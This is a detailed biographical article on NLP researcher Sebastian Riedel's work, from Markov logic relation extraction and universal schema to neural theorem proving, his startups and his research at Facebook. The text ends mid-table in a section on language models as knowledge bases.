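# Sebastian Riedel: a career in machine reading, from Edinburgh to UCL, Facebook AI Research and Google DeepMind

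## Edinburgh, Tokyo and Amherst: teaching programs to extract facts from text (to 2012)

Sebastian Riedel is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), the field of building programs that analyse and produce human language. His entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Sebastian Riedel 0001*, gives his affiliation as Google DeepMind and lists five earlier ones: the universities of Edinburgh, Tokyo and Massachusetts Amherst, University College London (UCL), and Facebook. He founded the Machine Reading group at UCL and co-founded Bloomsbury AI, which Facebook acquired in 2018. At least three other researchers share his name, including one at the robotics firm Agile Robots.

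Most of his work belongs to machine reading, which means turning text into knowledge that a program can query and reason with. For many years, that knowledge was usually stored in a knowledge base, a collection of facts that each link two things by a named relation, such as "Paris, capital of, France". Relation extraction is the task of filling a knowledge base from text. Given a sentence that names two things, a program has to decide which relation, if any, the sentence states between them.

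His later career also involves embeddings and language models. An embedding is a list of numbers, learned from data, that stands for a word, thing or relation, so that a program can compare meanings using arithmetic. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict missing words or the next word.

### Edinburgh: rules that a program may break

Riedel was already working on relation extraction at Edinburgh in 2005. He and Ewan Klein, his doctoral supervisor, entered a contest on finding interactions between genes in the abstracts of biomedical papers. For example, given a sentence reporting that the position of SpoIIE in the cell depends on the protein FtsZ, the program had to output that FtsZ acts on SpoIIE, not the other way round. *Genic Interaction Extraction with Semantic and Syntactic Chains* (Riedel and Klein, 2005) describes a system that collected candidate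 rules from the chain of grammatical links between two gene names and learned a weight for each rule.

The version they submitted scored 52.6% on F-measure, which combines precision (the share of a program's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that it finds). After the deadline they changed the rules describing pairs of genes that interact and added rules describing pairs that do *not*, and the score rose to 68.4%. Most of the gain came from the added rules, since the score without them was 55.9%.

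The weights came from Markov logic, a language that Richardson and Domingos had recently developed. In ordinary logic, a description of the world that violates a single rule is impossible. Markov logic gives each rule a weight, and violating the rule only makes the description less probable. This is useful for language because some of its rules have exceptions. For example, the agent of a verb (whoever performs the action) usually comes before the verb, but in a passive sentence it can come after it. Rules that should always hold, such as the rule that a verb has only one agent, get a very large weight.

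Formally, let x be what the program can observe, such as the words and the grammar of a sentence, and let y be a proposed answer. Each rule i has a weight wᵢ, and nᵢ(y, x) counts how many times the answer satisfies that rule. The score and the probability of the answer are then:

s(y, x) = Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(y, x)

p(y | x) = exp(s(y, x)) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, so the most probable answer is the one with the highest score.

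That search is the hard part, because a rule applies to every combination of things it could concern, and the combinations multiply quickly. For example, if citations A and B refer to the same paper, and B and C do too, then so do A and C. With 500 citations, this rule has 500³, or 125 million, instances. Neither of the two existing search methods worked well at such sizes. MaxWalkSAT starts from a random answer and repeatedly flips individual decisions to repair violated rules, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best answer. Integer linear programming (ILP) rewrites the problem as linear inequalities over whole numbers and guarantees the best answer, but it can take very long or run out of memory.

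### Cutting Plane Inference

Riedel made this search the subject of his doctorate. Miles Osborne was his second supervisor, and Domingos served on the thesis committee. Riedel first presented his solution at a conference in 2008, in *Improving the Accuracy and Efficiency of MAP Inference for Markov Logic*, and gave the full account in his thesis, *Efficient Prediction of Relational Structure and its Application to Natural Language Processing* (2009).

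The algorithm, Cutting Plane Inference, avoids writing out most of the rule instances. It starts with the rules that each involve only one unknown decision, because a program can settle those decisions separately with little computation. It then checks the answer against all the other rules, adds only the instances that the answer violates, and solves the enlarged problem. For a rule with a negative weight, which describes something unlikely, it instead adds the instances that the answer satisfies. The process repeats until the check finds no new instances to add. Riedel ran the check as a database query, so the program never had to hold the full list of instances in memory.

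For example, suppose a sentence has one verb and two phrases, and each phrase must be either the agent or the patient (whoever undergoes the action). Phrase A scores 2.0 as agent and 0.5 as patient. Phrase B scores 1.5 as agent and 1.0 as patient. The program first treats the phrases separately and makes both agents, for a total of 3.5. This breaks the rule that allows only one agent, so the program adds the rule for this pair of phrases and solves again. The best answer is now A as agent and B as patient, which scores 3.0, while the reverse scores 2.0. The program checks again, finds no violations and stops.

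If the one-agent rule were soft, with a penalty of 0.3, the program would keep two agents in the second round, because they would still be worth 3.5 − 0.3 = 3.2, more than 3.0. The loop would still end there, because the violated instance would already be part of the problem and there would be nothing new to add.

Leaving out so many instances does not make the final answer worse. Each one left out already adds as much as it can to the current answer's score, so no other answer can score higher on those instances. An exact solver has already found the best answer for the instances included, so that answer is also the best for the whole problem. Riedel also proved a more general bound. If the loop stops early, the answer's score falls short of the best possible by at most the solver's own error on the last small problem plus the absolute weights of the instances that the last check found.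 He could not guarantee how many rounds the loop would need.

He tested the method on two tasks. The first was semantic role labelling, finding the agent, patient and other participants of each verb. He trained on about 40,000 Wall Street Journal sentences and timed the solvers on 100 verbs. The second was citation matching, where the program had to work out which citations, authors, titles and venues were the same. The data was about 1,200 citations of some 120 computer science papers. In each task he ran MaxWalkSAT and ILP alone and then inside his loop. The table gives averages per problem. The instance counts leave out the simple rules that every solver starts with, and F1 is the F-measure on a scale from 0 to 1.

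| Task and solver | Time | Rule instances | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles, ILP alone | 4.6 s | 130,000 | 0.79 |
| Roles, ILP in the loop | 0.065 s | 8.6 | 0.79 |
| Roles, MaxWalkSAT alone | 6.5 s | 130,000 | 0.79 |
| Roles, MaxWalkSAT in the loop | 0.14 s | 8.6 | 0.79 |
| Citations, ILP alone | crashed after about an hour | 2 million | none |
| Citations, ILP in the loop | 1.7 min | 19,000 | 0.72 |
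| Citations, MaxWalkSAT alone | 4.3 min | 2 million | 0.21 |
| Citations, MaxWalkSAT in the loop | 2.7 min | 73,000 | 0.27 |

For role labelling, the loop made ILP about 70 times faster and MaxWalkSAT about 46 times faster, which Riedel rounds up to two orders of magnitude. Most of the time saved came from not having to build the full problem. Without the loop, ILP spent only 0.71 of its 4.6 seconds solving it. The simple rules also gave a good first answer, which needed only about nine corrections on average.

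Citation matching is the more impressive case, because the loop found provably best answers to a problem that the same solver could not finish by itself. The results also show that the method depends on its solver. With MaxWalkSAT, the loop did not finish in reasonable time, and when Riedel stopped it after 20 rounds, its answers still violated rules that should always hold. Even the best answer under a given set of weights can be inaccurate. The F1 of 0.72 was well below the figures of about 0.90 for citations and 0.84 for venues that Culotta and McCallum had reported in 2005 on a slightly larger version of the data. Riedel attributed the gap to how he had trained the weights.

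The loop grew out of a similar scheme that Riedel and his office mate James Clarke used in 2006 to parse sentences, adding hard constraints only when a parse violated them. The thesis extended the idea to soft rules and let users plug in any solver. Riedel and Ivan Meza-Ruiz also used it in a 2008 contest to label all the verbs and participants of a sentence together. In its track of the contest, their system got the most sentences entirely right on unfamiliar kinds of text and came second on familiar text. *RockIt* (2013), a system for Markov logic by other researchers, uses the same loop and also groups rule instances that behave alike.

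### Tokyo: events in biomedical papers

Riedel went from Edinburgh to the University of Tokyo, where he worked with Junichi Tsujii. He was probably there around 2009, since dblp lists Tokyo between Edinburgh and Amherst, and he was publishing from Amherst by September 2010.

There he returned to biology, the subject of the 2005 contest, to work on a harder problem, biomedical event extraction, which involves finding more than links between pairs of names. A sentence saying that one protein blocks the phosphorylation of another describes two events, the phosphorylation and the blocking, and the first is a participant in the second. A program that predicts each event separately can easily predict the blocking but miss the phosphorylation. Markov logic suits the problem because its rules can make such predictions depend on each other.

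Riedel's publications include *A Markov Logic Approach to Bio-Molecular Event Extraction*, written for the 2009 BioNLP shared task, a contest in which teams run their systems on the same biomedical texts. He continued to work on the subject at Amherst and published two papers at the 2011 contest's workshop. By then he was also using dual decomposition, which solves the parts of a problem separately and adjusts the solutions until they agree.

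### Amherst: learning from facts instead of labelled sentences

At Amherst, Riedel joined Andrew McCallum, who had co-authored those better citation-matching results. They worked on the shortage of training data for relation extractors. An extractor normally learns from sentences that people have labelled by hand, which is expensive. Knowledge bases already held millions of facts, and distant supervision uses those facts in place of the labels. If a knowledge base records that a person founded a company, the program collects every sentence that names both and treats each one as an example of how people write about founding a company.

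The weakness of distant supervision is that it treats every sentence mentioning a related pair as a statement of their relation. *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text* (Riedel, Yao and McCallum, 2010) gives the example of Roger McNamee, a founder of the investment firm Elevation Partners. One newspaper sentence says that he founded it, while another only calls him a managing director there. Distant supervision counts both as statements of founding, so the program learns that "a managing director at" indicates a founder, and then wrongly identifies people at other companies as founders.

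To see how often this happens, they matched facts from Freebase, a large collaborative knowledge base, to sentences in Wikipedia and the New York Times, then checked 100 matched sentences from each source for each of three relations. In the New York Times, 38% of the sentences for nationality, 35% for place of birth and 20% for one place containing another did not state the fact, an average of 31%. The rates for Wikipedia were 20%, 20% and 10%, which average about 17%, although the paper's text gives 13%. Wikipedia's lower rates are understandable because Freebase took much of its content from Wikipedia, whose articles set out basic facts about their subjects. A news story may mention a politician and a country together without stating that the politician is a citizen.

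They instead assumed only that if two things stand in a relation, at least one of the sentences naming both might express it. This weaker assumption is true much more often, but it doesn't identify which sentence expresses the relation. The model therefore has two kinds of unknown variable. One represents the relation between the pair, or the lack of one. Each sentence also has a yes-or-no variable for whether it expresses that relation, and only sentences marked "yes" count as evidence for it.

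During training, the program repeatedly proposes a new value for the relation together with one switch. It ranks the old and new states by the probability the model gives them and by a score based on Freebase, and adjusts its weights when the two rankings disagree. For a pair that Freebase lists as related, having at least one sentence switched on raises the score, but switching on more doesn't raise it further. For an unrelated pair, each switched-on sentence lowers the score by a point. The program can therefore leave the managing-director sentence off without penalty, as long as the sentence about founding is on.

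On the New York Times, 91% of the new model's 1,000 highest-ranked extractions were correct, compared with 87% for a model using the old assumption. Riedel and colleagues report this as a 31% reduction in error. That is a useful gain from changing one assumption, but the measure doesn't count the facts the program missed. The model also allowed only one relation per pair, so it couldn't record that someone both founded and runs a company. Later researchers kept the at-least-once assumption and dropped that restriction.

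In a companion paper of the same year, Yao, Riedel and McCallum used the idea behind much of Riedel's work up to then, which was to make decisions jointly. Their program decided on relations and on the types of the things involved at the same time, across many documents. On Wikipedia its precision was 4% higher than that of a program that made each decision in isolation, but no better than that of a pipeline that made the decisions one after the other.

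### Universal schema

Distant supervision still had to fit the language of a text to an existing list of relations. Freebase might have a relation for employment but none for teaching history at a university. Riedel developed universal schema with Yao, McCallum and Benjamin Marlin to include both kinds of relation, and published it in 2013 after his move to UCL. It treats the knowledge base's relations and the phrases found in text as one large set, and learns which of them imply which.

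Riedel's lecture slides, *Embedding Probabilistic Logic for Machine Reading*, show a table with a row for each pair of things and a column for each relation. One column is the database relation "employee", and others are phrases such as "X is professor at Y" or "X teaches history at Y". A cell holds a 1 if the knowledge base or the text supports that relation for that pair. Most cells are empty, and an empty cell means only that nobody has recorded the fact. The task is to estimate the probability that each empty cell should hold a 1.

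To do this the program learns an embedding v for each row and an embedding w for each column. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, which gives their dot product, v · w. A logistic function then turns that sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−v · w))

In an invented example with two-number embeddings, "professor at" is (3, −3) and "employee" is (2, −1). A historian and her university have the embedding (1.5, 0.5), which the program learned from a sentence describing her as a professor there. The dot product for "professor at" is 4.5 − 1.5 = 3, which gives a probability of 0.95. For "employee" it is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, a probability of 0.92, although that fact appears in no source. A caretaker and the same university have the embedding (2, 2.5), which gives a probability of 0.82 for "employee" and only 0.18 for "professor at". With these numbers,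 the program can infer that a professor is an employee without inferring that every employee is a professor, and nobody has to write this rule by hand.

The full system combined this model with two others: a conventional classifier that predicts a relation directly from the other phrases seen with the same pair, and a model that learned what kinds of things each relation can connect, so that the system would not list a museum as someone's parent. Riedel compared the combination with three earlier systems on relations from Freebase, using average precision, which is higher when a system ranks correct facts above wrong ones. The weighted mean over the relations was 0.69, against 0.57 for the best of the earlier systems, by Surdeanu and colleagues (2012). The score for employment rose from 0.70 to 0.79, but the score for the relation between parents and children fell from 0.58 to 0.39. Training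 took about 45 minutes for 4,000 relations and some 50,000 pairs.

Universal schema differs from Riedel's Edinburgh thesis more in method than in aim. In his slides, Riedel notes that with logical languages such as Markov logic, finding an answer takes a lot of computation and the rules are hard to learn. Cutting Plane Inference had eased the first problem. Universal schema largely avoided both, because it computed an answer with one dot product and learned the implications from the training data. However, it gave each phrase a separate column with its own embedding, so a phrase that was not in the training data had no embedding, even if it was close in meaning to a familiar one.

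Riedel was at UCL by May 2013, when he advertised in *Postdoc Position in NLP and Machine Learning at the University College London* for a researcher to extract structured information from BBC news and archives. A second notice that August, *Postdoc in NLP and Machine Learning at the University College London*, was for a researcher to build on universal schema and extract large networks of facts from the web.

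## The UCL Machine Reading group and its doctoral students

The second notice described the UCL Machine Reading lab as "newly established", although Riedel had already mentioned it in the BBC notice that May. He was first a lecturer, the title he uses in an example sentence in his lecture slides. Naver Labs Europe, an industrial research centre, lists him as a senior lecturer in an undated talk abstract. By April 2018 he was a reader, traditionally the rank just below professor in British universities, according to City, University of London's *ML seminar, Wed 11 Apr, 2pm* (2018). He was also head of research at Bloomsbury AI by then.

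The lab soon worked on more than relation extraction. In *Job*, an advertisement for another post, Riedel (2014) described a "rapidly-expanding group" that wanted to build programs to answer questions, check facts and pass multiple-choice science exams. A year later, a notice by Groth (2015), of the publisher Elsevier's research arm, put the lab at 10 researchers. The notice was for a joint project to build a program that could read scientific articles and answer questions such as which methods exist for a given problem.

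### Grants from Google and the Allen foundation

The August 2013 post drew on a Google research award that Riedel shared with McCallum. *Natural Language Understanding-focused awards announced* (Ciaramita and Harper, 2013) gives the project's title as "Populating a Knowledge Base of Compositional Universal Schema". "Compositional" presumably refers to building a phrase's embedding from its words, which would extend universal schema to unfamiliar phrases. Google awarded a little over $1.2 million to six projects, an average of about $200,000 each.

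Riedel received a larger grant in 2014, when the Paul G. Allen Family Foundation named him an Allen Distinguished Investigator. He proposed to convert knowledge from text into vectors (lists of numbers, such as embeddings) and approximate logical reasoning with algebra on those vectors. More than 100 teams applied, and five projects received a total of $5.7 million over three years, according to Xconomy's *Paul Allen’s Artificial Intelligence Push, Research Grants*.

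Riedel's share was probably about $1 million. The University of Washington's computer science department lists grants of $1.2 million, $1.5 million and $1 million for three of the projects. That leaves about $2 million for Riedel and Devi Parikh of Virginia Tech, and The American Bazaar puts Parikh's grant at close to $1 million. The estimate also fits the call for proposals, which offered $1 million to $2 million per project, as relayed in Vanderbilt University's *University-wide limited submission opportunity* (2014).

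### Combining logic with vectors

In his talks from 2015 to 2018, Riedel argued that machine reading needed both logic and vectors. Logic can express complicated knowledge and produce proofs that people can check. But someone has to supply the rules, text is noisy, and Markov logic, which tolerates noise, often scales poorly. Embeddings scale well and cope with noise, but they are hard to inspect or instruct. In the abstract for his Naver Labs Europe talk, he asked what a proof would be in a system made of embeddings, and how a person could add a rule to one.

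His group also worked on the embeddings themselves. Universal schema had one embedding for each pair of entities, so it had no information about a pair that never appeared together. ComplEx, which Riedel published in 2016 with Théo Trouillon, Johannes Welbl and two others, gives each entity its own embedding and uses complex numbers. If a model just multiplies three lists of ordinary numbers, it gives "Paris, capital of, France" and "France, capital of, Paris" the same score. ComplEx changes the sign of the imaginary part of the second entity's embedding, so the order can affect the score.

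Riedel, Tim Dettmers and others published ConvE in 2018. The model arranges the embeddings of an entity and a relation in a grid and passes small filters over it, much as image-recognition networks do with pixels. The filters reuse the same few weights across the grid, so the model can combine the embeddings in more complicated ways without becoming much larger.

Neither method lets a person tell the program that every professor is an employee. Riedel's slides from 2015 describe two ways to add such a rule to universal schema. The simpler one is to apply the rule before training and add the resulting facts to the data, so everyone listed as a professor is also listed as an employee. However, this enforces the rule only for pairs already in the data. The other is to train on the facts and the rule together, adjusting the embeddings whenever the predictions break the rule.

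In his doctoral thesis, *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing* (2017), which Riedel supervised, Rocktäschel found that joint training worked significantly better. With it, the program could even learn relations for which it had no Freebase facts, using rules that linked them to phrases in text. But the program still had to apply each rule to individual pairs, which became too slow with many rules.

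Rocktäschel therefore also tested a method that constrains only the embeddings of the relations. If the numbers in a pair's embedding are never negative, and each number for "employee" is at least as large as the corresponding number for "professor at", then "employee" scores at least as high as "professor at" for every pair. A single constraint on the two relations is thus enough to enforce the rule for all pairs. This works for simple implications, but not for rules that chain several facts together.

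### Learning inside a programming language

By 2018 Riedel wanted to combine the two approaches more closely. In his abstract for City, University of London, he noted that neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting large numbers of weights) were mostly finding answers stated directly in a text. He wanted them to reason about what they had read, in a way that people could inspect and control. He proposed building networks that work like a programming language's interpreter, the software that carries out a program step by step. People could then write part of the program and read what the network had learned.

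Riedel built one of these interpreters with Matko Bošnjak, Rocktäschel and Jason Naradowsky for Forth, a language in which a program is a sequence of commands. A programmer writes an outline with gaps, and the network learns to fill them from examples of inputs and correct outputs. Riedel's *Machine Reading and Reasoning with Neural Program Interpreters* uses the example of a word problem in which Isabel uploads two pictures from her phone and four from her camera, then divides them equally among three albums. The network has to pick out the numbers, put them in the right order and choose the operations, which gives (2 + 4) / 3 = 2.

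It solved 96% of such problems, compared with 55.5% for a 2015 method by Roy and Roth. A standard neural network reached 95%, but on an easier version of the task. The advantage was clearer in sorting, where the outline already contained most of the algorithm. The interpreter sorted lists of eight numbers perfectly even after training on shorter ones, while a standard network's accuracy fell as low as 37.9%. Riedel acknowledged that such interpreters were hard to train and had trouble learning long programs.

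### The neural theorem prover

The other interpreter was for Prolog, a language based on logic. Prolog answers a query by working backwards. It looks for stored facts and rules whose conclusions match the query, then tries to prove each condition of a matching rule in the same way. Names have to match exactly, so Prolog cannot use a rule about "grandfather of" to answer a query about "grandpa of".

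Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017), in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, kept this procedure but compared names by their embeddings. If θₐ and θ_b are the embeddings of the names a and b, their match has the score:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖θₐ − θ_b‖)

The double bars stand for the distance between the embeddings. Identical names score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the distance grows. A variable such as X in a rule can stand for anything at no cost. The score of a proof is the score of its weakest match, and the program answers with its best proof:

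score(query) = max over proofs ( min over matches in the proof k(a, b) )

For example, suppose a knowledge base contains the facts "Abe, father of, Homer" and "Homer, father of, Bart". It also has a rule that X is a grandfather of Y if X is the father of Z and Z is a parent of Y. The query is whether Abe is the grandpa of Bart. Let the distance between "grandpa of" and "grandfather of" be 0.1, and the distance between "father of" and "parent of" be 0.3. The proof then runs as follows:

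1. The query matches the rule's conclusion, with Abe as X and Bart as Y. The names of the two relations differ slightly, so the score is exp(−0.1), or 0.90.
2. The program has to prove that Abe is the father of some Z. The first fact matches exactly and makes Z Homer, and the score stays at 0.90.
3. The program has to prove that Homer is a parent of Bart. The second fact has "father of" instead of "parent of", so this match scores exp(−0.3), or 0.74. That is now the weakest match, and the whole proof scores 0.74.

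The program also tries other proofs, such as comparing the query directly with "Homer, father of, Bart". That proof requires matching "grandpa of" with "father of" and Abe with Homer. If the worse of those matches scores 0.30, the program keeps the proof that uses the rule.

Because the score depends on distances between embeddings, the program can calculate how to move the embeddings to raise or lower the score. During training, the program hides a known fact, tries to prove it from the rest, and adjusts the embeddings to raise its score. It also creates false facts by swapping random things into known ones, and adjusts the embeddings to lower their scores.

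The prover can learn rules in the same way. The user gives it a template, such as "X r Y if X s Z and Z t Y", in which r, s and t are unknown relations, each with its own embedding. After training, the program finds the known relation closest to each unknown one so that people can read the rule.

Training starts slowly, because the embeddings are random at first and each query improves only its best proof. Rocktäschel and Riedel therefore trained a second version together with ComplEx, using the same embeddings for both models. They tested the two versions against ComplEx on four small knowledge bases: Countries (which countries border each other and where they lie), Kinship (family terms), Nations (relations between states) and UMLS (medical concepts).

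In the hardest Countries task, the program had to work out a country's region without being given its subregion or its neighbours' regions. It could do so by looking at the neighbours of those neighbours. The Countries scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, in percent. The other scores are mean reciprocal ranks, where 1 means the program always ranked the true fact above its false variants.

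| Knowledge base | ComplEx | Prover alone | Prover trained with ComplEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, hardest task | 48.4 | 56.7 | 77.3 |
| Kinship | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Nations | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| UMLS | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The result for Countries is the strongest evidence for the method, because the task depends on chaining facts and ComplEx scores each fact separately. But the prover alone was unreliable even on this task, with a standard deviation of 17.6 points over ten runs. Rocktäschel and Riedel report that the combined version beat ComplEx on three of the four knowledge bases, but the scores in their table show it ahead on only two, Countries and UMLS. On Kinship, the combined version ranked the true fact first more often than ComplEx did (76% of the time against 70%), but ranked it in the top three and top ten less often.

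It also produced rules that people could read. For Countries, it learned with a confidence of 0.90 that if one place is inside a second, and the second is inside a third, then the first is inside the third. It gave a confidence of 0.63 to the rule that a country lies in the same region as its neighbour, which is often true but fails at the edge of a region.

### Making the prover faster

The prover had the same weakness that Riedel had criticised in logical systems. If a knowledge base holds 1,000 facts and a rule has two conditions joined by an unknown Z, the first condition gives 1,000 possible values of Z. For each value, the program compares the second condition with all 1,000 facts, which produces a million proof scores for one rule. Ordinary Prolog abandons a proof as soon as two names differ, but in this prover any two names match to some degree, so it can rule out almost no proofs.

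Rocktäschel and Riedel reduced the computation by keeping only the most promising partial proofs after the first condition. Even so, Riedel put the limit at fewer than 10,000 facts, while Freebase had about 637 million. At Edinburgh, he had dealt with a similar problem of scale by adding only the rule instances that the current answer violated. That method relied on a clear test for which instances to leave out, which the prover lacked.

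In *Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale* (2018), Minervini, Bošnjak and colleagues used the fact that only the best proof determines the answer. They looked for the stored fact that best matched a query by finding the nearest embedding, for which fast approximate methods already existed. This saved enough memory to train on WordNet, a database of English word meanings, with 112,581 training facts.

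Compared with the original prover without ComplEx, the score on the hardest Countries task rose from 56.7 to 85.6, but the mean reciprocal rank on UMLS fell from 0.88 to 0.76, possibly because the approximate search sometimes missed the closest fact. On WordNet, the prover classified 65.7% of test facts correctly, slightly below the 68.3% achieved by a simple older embedding model.

Some of the rules it learned from WordNet were sensible, such as the rule that if Y is a type of X, then X has Y as an instance. Another rule, that X has Y as a part if Y is similar to X, was false but had a confidence of 0.998, because confidence measures only how closely the learned embeddings match known relations. People could read the rules but still had to judge whether they were true.

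A year later, Minervini, Bošnjak and colleagues (2019) applied the same idea to rules in *Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language*, trying only the rules whose conclusions were close to the query. They report that the method was about as accurate as the original prover with a fraction of the computation, and that its results on large knowledge bases were competitive.

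They also let the prover use phrases from text as facts, embedding each phrase as the average of its word embeddings. Unlike universal schema, this method can embed a new phrase as long as its words are familiar. But averaging ignores word order, so "X acquired Y" and "Y acquired X" get the same embedding. *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2020) took a different approach to scaling by training the prover to generate a small set of rules for each query instead of searching a fixed list.

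### WikiHop: combining facts from several documents

The original prover needed its facts in a knowledge base, but the lab aimed to reason over ordinary text. Riedel, Welbl and Pontus Stenetorp built the WikiHop dataset to test whether programs could do this. One question in it asks for the nationality of the snooker player Jamie Burnett. According to the first document, Burnett comes from Hamilton in South Lanarkshire, and according to another, South Lanarkshire is in Scotland. A third, about a tournament he played in China, supplies a wrong answer choice. The researchers created such questions automatically by taking a fact from a knowledge base and looking for a chain of documents that linked the two entities in it.

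BiDAF, a neural network for reading comprehension, answered 42.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 11.5% for random guessing. In a separate test of whether it combined documents, Riedel and his co-authors removed relevant documents but kept the ones containing the answer. BiDAF's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 44.6%, so it made some use of the other documents but could often find the answer without them. On MedHop, a companion dataset of medical texts, its accuracy fell only from 33.7% to 30.4%.

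### Students and postdocs

Tim Rocktäschel did his doctorate in the group from about 2013 to 2017, with a scholarship from Microsoft Research and later a Google fellowship. His University of Oxford profile, *Tim Rocktäschel*, and his thesis both name Riedel as his supervisor. Thore Graepel and Daniel Tarlow were second supervisors. The thesis covers the neural theorem prover and the work on adding rules to embeddings, and has a chapter on deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

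Rocktäschel then did postdoctoral research at Oxford and, according to Rocktäschel's website, worked at Facebook's AI research lab and Google DeepMind and became a professor at UCL. Pratty (2026) reported in *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m* that Rocktäschel and Richard Socher have since founded Recursive Superintelligence, a London company that aims to build self-improving AI. The company's funding round eventually reached $650 million, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*.

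Rocktäschel thanks Bošnjak, Welbl, Marzieh Saeidi, George Spithourakis and Ivan Sanchez as lab mates but does not name their supervisors. Bošnjak had moved to DeepMind by the time the 2019 paper on the prover came out.

Andreas Vlachos joined the group as a postdoc and is now a professor of natural language processing and machine learning at the University of Cambridge, where his research includes automated fact checking. Rocktäschel also credits Vlachos with guidance during his doctorate, along with Minervini, Stenetorp, Naradowsky, Isabelle Augenstein and Thomas Demeester, who all spent time at the lab.

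## Bloomsbury AI and Facebook AI Research (2015 to the early 2020s)

Riedel's work with Vlachos on fact checking began at UCL and led to a company. In *Fact Checking* (2014), Vlachos and Riedel defined the task as giving a truth value to a claim made in a particular context. They examined 221 statements that journalists at the British broadcaster Channel 4 and the American website PolitiFact had checked, and put the verdicts on a five-point scale from true to false.

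The scale needed ratings between true and false because some verdicts depend on how a claim is interpreted. For example, the British finance minister George Osborne said that real household disposable income was rising. Income was higher in 2012 than in 2011, but lower in the latest four quarters than in the four before. Channel 4's verdict amounted to "half true".

Vlachos and Riedel kept only 106 of the statements. They left out predictions, claims about causes, claims that were not about facts, and claims that journalists had checked using data that was not online. They proposed, but did not build, a fact-checking program with four stages: pick out the statements to check, turn each into questions, find the answers in suitable sources, and reach a verdict. They also pointed out that even a program that only found the relevant sources would help journalists, an idea Riedel returned to at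 Facebook.

### Factmata

Vlachos and Riedel set up the fact-checking company Factmata with Dhruv Ghulati and Robert Stojnic, according to Gates Cambridge's *Checking the facts in an era of fake news* (2017). Ghulati ran the company, and Global University Venturing reported in July 2018 that Riedel was an adviser.

Google's Digital News Initiative gave Factmata €50,000 in November 2016, according to Nieman Lab (2018). Mark Cuban and other investors then contributed $750,000, and the co-founders of Twitter and Craigslist, Biz Stone and Craig Newmark, invested later. Bloomberg's *Twitter, Craigslist Co-Founders Back Fact-Checking Startup Factmata* explains that many automated fact checkers relied on information about a news story, such as its metadata. Factmata analysed the story's wording, including whether it backed up its assertions and attributed them to reputable sources.

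Factmata soon moved away from checking individual claims. Google News Initiative's *Factmata* describes the company's main work around 2018 as scanning web pages to warn advertisers about inappropriate content. The communications company Cision bought Factmata in November 2022 for an undisclosed price, according to CapEQ's *Factmata acquired by Cision*. By then Factmata had seven employees, and its software tracked what people said online about brands.

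### Bloomsbury AI and its product Cape

Riedel co-founded Bloomsbury AI in 2015 with Guillaume Bouchard, its chief executive, and Luis Ulloa. Digital Catapult's *Bloomsbury AI* describes the company as a spin-off from the UCL group. Legal IT Insider's *Facebook confirms it is to buy Allen & Overy Fuse startup* dates the founding to April 2017, but it may have confused this with the company's fundraising, which it dates to the same month. The same article names Ulloa as chief technology officer. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook acquires UK AI and natural language startup* (2018) lists Riedel as both chief technology officer and head of research, but his own seminar biography from April 2018 lists only the research post.

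The company went through Entrepreneur First, a programme that helps people start technology companies, and received $13,600 from it in 2016. Its other backers included Seedcamp, IQ Capital, Fly Ventures, the UCL Technology Fund and William Tunstall-Pedoe, who had helped develop Amazon's Alexa. It raised about $1.7 million in total.

Bloomsbury AI's product, Cape, answered questions about documents users supplied. For example, a user could upload a Wikipedia article on football and ask "What is football?" The company wanted large organisations such as law firms to use Cape on their own files, and one law firm, Allen & Overy, admitted the company to its technology incubator.

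At first, the company needed one model to answer questions about a single paragraph and another for documents of roughly 16 to 30 paragraphs. Digital Catapult, which supports British technology companies, lent it powerful computers, which it used to train one model that did both. The company's public code on GitHub shows that Cape's reading model built on document-qa, a question-answering library.

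### Why Facebook wanted the team

On 3 July 2018 Facebook announced that "the team behind Bloomsbury AI has agreed to join Facebook in London". It did not disclose a price. TechCrunch's sources put the price at $23 million to $30 million in cash and shares, and the Telegraph's source put it at $20 million to $30 million, as SiliconANGLE's *Facebook reported to have acquired Bloomsbury AI to help combat ‘fake news’* (2018) and other outlets reported. Facebook never confirmed these figures.

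The press gave two reasons for the deal. TechCrunch's sources said Facebook would use Bloomsbury AI's expertise to fight fake news, and Engadget saw some support for this in Riedel's connection with Factmata. Business Insider's *Facebook has hired the team behind UK startup Bloomsbury AI* (2018) instead reported that Facebook wanted the staff rather than the product.

The evidence better supports the second account. Facebook's announcement mentioned research on language but not fake news. Later that month, Facebook said the team would join Facebook AI Research (FAIR) and continue working on systems that understand and reason about text. Riedel's publications from FAIR fit that description. His link to Factmata shows he knew about fact checking, but not that Facebook hired him for it. The two purposes also overlapped, since several of his projects at FAIR involved checking claims against sources.

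Facebook let many FAIR researchers divide their time between the laboratory and a university, and Riedel's papers from this period list both FAIR and UCL as his affiliations.

### Facts stored in a language model

Until then, Riedel had mostly worked on programs that extract facts from text and store them separately. Language models such as BERT, which Google had trained to fill in missing words in Wikipedia and books, might make that extraction unnecessary. If a model could complete "Dante was born in ___", it might already hold the fact.

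Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues tested this on a large scale in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). Riedel was the last of seven authors, a position that often goes to a senior researcher but does not show what each author contributed.

For each relation, they wrote a sentence with a gap, filled in the subject of each fact, and had each model rank about 21,000 words for the gap. A model got a fact right if it ranked the correct word first. They did not train the models any further for the task.

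They compared the models with two simpler methods. The first gave the same answer for every fact of a given relation, whichever was most common in the test. The second was a conventional relation extractor, which received the Wikipedia sentences that stated the facts. They also made its task easier by letting it get credit for finding the right relation in a sentence, even if it had linked the wrong things. The table gives the percentage of facts each method got right, with BERT-large, the best of the language models, in the last column.

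| Type of fact | Facts | Most common answer | Relation extractor | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 2,937 | 4.6 | 13.8 | 16.1 |
| Date of birth | 1,825 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
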